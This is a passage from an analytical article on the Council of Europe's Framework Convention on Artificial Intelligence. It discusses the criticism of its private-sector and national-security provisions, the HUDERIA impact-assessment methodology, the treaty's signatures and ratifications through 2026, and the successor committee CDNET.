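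The final text does not exclude companies, so it avoids the result both statements warned against. However, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions criticised the text the CAI approved. It argued that a separate approach to the private sector, including non-binding regulation, "creates an important protection gap", because private entities develop and use many AI systems.

PACE took the same view in its opinion of 18 April 2024, calling the arrangement "a significant loophole". PACE announced that day that the vote was unanimous, and *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* gives the count as 66 to none. PACE objected that the declarations would make Parties' obligations hard to predict. It also said the arrangement conflicted with states' "positive obligations" under human rights law, which require them to protect people from abuses by others, including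 companies.

PACE asked all Council of Europe member states to declare that they would apply Chapters II to VI in full to companies. It also asked the Conference of the Parties to review how every Party dealt with the private sector. It did not propose new text for Article 3(1)(b), because Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen the compromise.

The main defence of Article 3(1)(b) is that the duty to address risks from private companies is binding. The European Convention on Human Rights also applies to companies indirectly, because the European Court can hold a state responsible for failing to protect people from them. This is a reply to the charge that companies have a blank check, but not to PACE's objection that each Party could now choose which standards to apply to companies. PACE was not objecting to the indirect approach, since the early drafts also worked through duties on states.

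The comparison with the European Convention also offers less reassurance about Parties outside Europe. Council of Europe members already have positive obligations that the European Court can enforce. Other Parties may have similar duties under other treaties, such as the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but the European Court has no jurisdiction over them. PACE also expected that these states might choose not to apply the treaty's obligations to companies.

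Another defence is that the Convention needed flexible rules to attract a wide membership. PACE itself accepted that the drafters had to accommodate different legal and political systems. According to Hoxtell, most governments preferred a treaty that many states would join. A strict treaty would do little about companies in countries that refused to ratify it.

This explains why the negotiators wanted flexibility, but not why they offered it to every Party. Under a conditional opt-out, full coverage would have been the default, and only states that objected would have needed to opt out. Campaigners made a similar point in a letter to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken. They argued that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself instead of asking all the other states to give up safeguards.

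The declaration system has some advantages over a simple opt-out. Every Party must address risks from private actors, tell the other Parties how it intends to do so, and later report on what it has done. But at least one opt-out proposal also included a duty to take steps against these risks, so the negotiators could have kept a minimum duty for all without giving every Party a choice.

### The criticism of the security and defence exemptions

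The open letter's signatories argued that nothing justified an "unconditional waiving of the safeguards" that usually apply to security and defence. The human rights institutions pointed to surveillance and data collection, which can affect privacy and freedom of expression and assembly. Amnesty International asked PACE to reject blanket exemptions for national security, defence and research.

The Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, saw no reason to exempt security services from this treaty alone. It argued that the Convention only adapts existing human rights to AI, and that those rights already apply to security services. The Conference wanted national security to be a ground for lawful, necessary and proportionate restrictions instead.

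PACE proposed an amendment that would have let a Party restrict the treaty's provisions where AI activities were "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests" and consistent with international law. The treaty would have applied to security services by default, and a Party would have needed a reason to depart from it. Ævarsdóttir based the wording partly on the narrowest proposal in the December draft. She noted that Convention 108+, the updated data protection treaty, also covers national security while allowing exceptions.

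PACE also wanted to delete the separate exclusion of defence. CAHAI had treated the Council of Europe's Statute as a decisive reason to keep it. Ævarsdóttir replied that the European Convention on Human Rights, itself a Council of Europe treaty, applies when military activities interfere with human rights. Her example shows that the Statute has not prevented the organisation's human rights law from applying to the armed forces, but it does not show that states were willing to accept new rules on military AI.

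The Committee of Ministers did not take up either amendment. Article 3 did not change in substance between the draft the Committee sent to PACE in March and the treaty it adopted in May.

Activities covered by the security exemption must still respect international law. The Explanatory Report confirms that any interference with human rights must have a legal basis and be necessary and proportionate. The exemption therefore does not make unlawful surveillance lawful, and the open letter's phrase "unconditional waiving" is an overstatement if it refers to existing human rights law.

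But existing law does not replace the duties that the Convention adds. For exempt activities, the Convention does not require a Party to assess an AI system's risks, document its use or provide independent oversight. These duties matter particularly in intelligence work, where people often do not know that a system has identified them and so have little chance to complain. They also weaken the Conference of INGOs' argument that a treaty without new rights should place no burden on security services, because governments may have wanted the exemption to avoid the treaty's new procedures.

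The Convention does not define "national security interests" either, so each Party will initially decide what the exemption covers. For example, a government might classify monitoring a protest as a security matter, while the organisers regard it as ordinary policing. A court could still review the surveillance under human rights law, but the Convention has no court of its own to decide whether the exemption applies.

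Several critics hoped the Conference of the Parties would improve the treaty over time. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director, wrote that the agreed draft fell short of the expectations CAHAI's final report had raised, and that he had pushed for stronger rules on companies and national security. He hoped the Conference would develop the treaty as similar committees had developed the conventions on data protection and cybercrime. Such progress is more plausible for companies than for security services, because Article 24 requires Parties to report on what they do about public authorities and private actors under Article 3(1), but not on activities they exempt for national security.

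## Strojin's comments and the treaty's progress since 2024

Strojin's one readily available comment on the outcome is more neutral than Kleijssen's. It is a one-paragraph abstract he wrote in March 2024 for a conference on AI and human rights at the University of Ljubljana on 13 and 14 June. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Sancin, Kovič Dine et al., 2024) includes it with the other abstracts.

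### Strojin's abstract

In the abstract, Strojin says that the Convention and the EU's AI Act both started from AI's effects on human rights and built on earlier human rights instruments for other technologies. Both were initially meant to apply across sectors, match duties to risks, avoid favouring particular technologies and stay useful as technology changed. Elements relating to "technology, commercialization, constitutional and political organization, and various strategic interests" influenced both texts during the negotiations.

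The starting principles resemble those Strojin had presented at Bled in 2021. In the 2024 abstract, he added that other interests helped to shape the result, but did not say whose they were, which provisions they changed or whether they weakened the texts. Some of the phrases could equally describe the dispute over private companies or the negotiations on the AI Act. The abstract does not mention the Convention's rule on companies or its exemptions for national security and defence.

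Strojin wrote the abstract before the Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention. He proposed to examine how these influences had affected the final texts and how effective the two instruments might be, but the abstract does not give his answers. In the introduction to the proceedings, the conference chair Vasilka Sancin wrote that his contribution highlighted the Convention's adoption, which she called a "landmark". He may have said more in talks or interviews, but the abstract is too short to show whether he was satisfied with the treaty.

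By then Strojin was a vice-chair of the CAI and a partner at Deloitte Legal in Slovenia, where he headed the firm's Central European centre on AI regulation. Deloitte's profile page, *Gregor Strojin*, lists governance, compliance and AI literacy as the centre's main subjects.

At its September 2024 plenary, the CAI elected Mario Hernández Ramos, a Spanish professor of constitutional law, as chair, and Schneider moved to vice-chair. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page does not name Strojin as a bureau member. He was also absent from Slovenia's delegation when the CAI's successor first met in April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2026). Valcke, CAHAI's former vice-chair, attended for Belgium, and Kleijssen for ALLAI, a civil society organisation.

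### HUDERIA after the treaty

HUDERIA, the impact assessment that CAHAI had proposed, took longer to complete than the treaty. Leslie, Burr and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London first turned CAHAI's four-step outline into a detailed proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI Systems* (2022). The proposal had four parts. A preliminary analysis of the system's context would show how much scrutiny the project needed. The project team would then consult the people affected, assess the system's impacts and prepare an "assurance case". There the team would make claims about what it had achieved, such as that the system did not discriminate, and give evidence for each one.

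The CAI discussed a first draft of its own method, the HUDERIA Methodology, in September 2024 and adopted it at its plenary in late November. The Council of Europe announced it on 2 December. The Methodology keeps the first three parts of the Turing proposal but replaces the assurance case with a plan for reducing the risks.

An employer that wants to use software to rank job applicants could apply the method as follows:

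1. *Context-based risk analysis (COBRA).* The employer examines what the software is for, how its developers built it and where it will be used. If the developers trained it on past hiring decisions, it may repeat past discrimination.
2. *Stakeholder engagement.* The employer consults people whom the software could affect, such as applicants and staff representatives, who may know of problems the developers have missed.
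3. *Risk and impact assessment.* The employer estimates how likely discrimination is, how serious it would be, how many people it would affect and whether the harm could be undone.
4. *Mitigation plan.* The employer decides how to reduce the risk, perhaps by changing the software or having a person review rejections. It repeats the assessment when the system or its use changes.

HUDERIA is not legally binding. Article 16 of the Convention requires Parties to have measures for assessing and reducing risks, but they can use a method other than HUDERIA. The negotiators left the detailed procedure to guidance.

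Work on practical tools has continued under the name "HUDERIA Model". A resource for the COBRA step already exists. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), on the April meeting of the CAI's successor, describes five further components: stakeholder engagement, roles and responsibilities, public procurement, compatibility with other methods, and templates for the paperwork. Leslie advised the committee on the first three. The roles and responsibilities component returns to CAHAI's question of who is responsible for managing the risks, which is not a separate step in the Methodology.

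In April, the committee had a draft of the component on stakeholder engagement, though some members wanted it to focus more on what is distinctive about AI. It had only discussion papers on responsibilities and procurement, and it postponed the templates. Members also wanted HUDERIA to be practical for small and medium-sized companies. The secretariat presented plans for a possible online tool and a training programme on health, organised with the OECD and the Council of Europe's biomedicine committee.

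There is some evidence of interest in HUDERIA outside the Council of Europe. Egypt and South Korea told the April meeting that it was important to align national approaches with international models such as HUDERIA, and several organisations said they used it or drew on it. But all of them were seeking observer status, and their statements don't show how often anyone has completed an assessment or whether doing so changed an AI system.

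### Signatures and ratifications

The Convention has attracted signatures steadily but very few ratifications. It had ten signatories on the first day, including the European Union, and eleven more had signed by June 2026.

| Date | New signatories |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, European Union, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro |
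| 11 February 2025 | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania |

The EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states, so they are not listed separately. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have also signed. They are five of the eleven non-European observer states from the negotiations, if the eleven include the Holy See.

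In a December 2025 article, Stoyanova counted no ratifications of the convention. The EU was the first to ratify it, on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reported 21 signatures as of that September and listed the EU as the first Party. In late October, the Dutch government's table for the treaty still listed no other ratification.

According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify the Convention for it to enter into force, including at least three Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not itself a member state, although all its members are. Four more ratifications are still needed, at least three of them by member states.

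The Convention is not in force as of December 2026. Even if four more signatories had ratified it at the beginning of November, the waiting period would have lasted into February 2027.

Several governments are working towards ratification. Moldova, Canada and Israel told the April meeting that they were trying to speed it up, and Switzerland's route to ratification was a subject of the anniversary conference in Zurich in September. If all four ratified, the Convention would have five ratifications, but only those of Moldova and Switzerland would be from member states, so it would still need one more member state to ratify.

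The delay also limits who can join. CAHAI had wanted a treaty open to states around the world, but until the Convention is in force, only the EU, Council of Europe members and the non-member states that helped draft it can sign. Countries such as Brazil and Ghana, which have sent representatives to the successor committee but did not take part in the negotiations, must wait.

### The EU's approval

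The EU needed separate decisions to sign the Convention and to ratify it. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, authorised the EU to sign on 28 August 2024 (European Commission, 2025). Ratification also required the European Parliament's consent.

The European Parliament gave its consent in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The headline refers to signature, but the EU had already signed by then. The vote allowed the EU to ratify the convention, which it did in Chișinău, Moldova, during a session of the Committee of Ministers (Council of Europe, 2026).

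### Declarations on private companies

Article 3 lets each Party choose how to deal with private companies' use of AI, and three signatories have declared their choice.

When it signed the Convention, Norway declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. PACE had asked all member states to take this approach.

Ukraine instead chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed. Its declaration largely repeats the wording of Article 3 without specifying the measures. A second declaration excludes Ukrainian territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains control of it.

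The EU declared on ratification that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It said it would do so by implementing the AI Act, and that other EU law "may also apply". For systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, the EU may have to rely on rules such as data protection law to meet some of the Convention's general duties.

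These three declarations do not show whether PACE was right that states outside Europe would avoid applying the full rules to companies, because none of the five non-European signatories has made a declaration yet. They can wait until they ratify, as can the United Kingdom, which also wanted flexibility during the negotiations.

### The United States under President Trump

The United States signed the Convention under President Joe Biden, four months before Donald Trump returned to office, but has not ratified it. The Dutch table still listed the US signature in October 2026. The Trump administration does not appear to have said publicly whether it intends to ratify the Convention or withdraw the signature.

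In February 2025 the administration refused to sign a declaration on inclusive, ethical and safe AI at an international summit in Paris. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* reported that Vice President Vance warned that regulation could "kill a transformative industry". This suggests the administration has little enthusiasm for new international rules, but the declaration was separate from the Convention. The United Kingdom also refused to sign the declaration but has continued to take part in the Council of Europe's work on AI. Canada and Japan signed the Convention during the same summit.

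At the successor committee's meeting in April 2026, the only American participant was an economic assistant from the US observer office in Strasbourg. Canada and Japan each had four participants, and Israel had seven. According to Hoxtell, the United States had been one of the two dominant participants in the negotiations. Its attendance in April does not suggest that ratification is an American priority, though one meeting is weak evidence of a government's policy.

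### The CAI's successor

The CAI's mandate ended in 2025. The Committee of Ministers replaced the CAI with the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which began work on 1 January 2026. Its current mandate runs until the end of 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025). Hernández Ramos and Schneider kept their posts as chair and vice-chair.

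CDNET has a wider scope than the CAI had. At their first meeting, members discussed whether to cover only AI or other new technologies too. Suggestions included quantum computing, technologies that interact with the brain, AI companions and robots. The committee is preparing a study of trends in AI that raise particular issues for human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

CDNET is also the Convention's "custodian" until the Conference of the Parties exists, according to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*. This has mainly meant encouraging governments to sign and ratify the Convention. The secretariat and the former CAI leadership reported almost a hundred promotional activities between the CAI's last plenary and CDNET's first. Parties will not have to report on how they carry out the Convention until after it enters into force.
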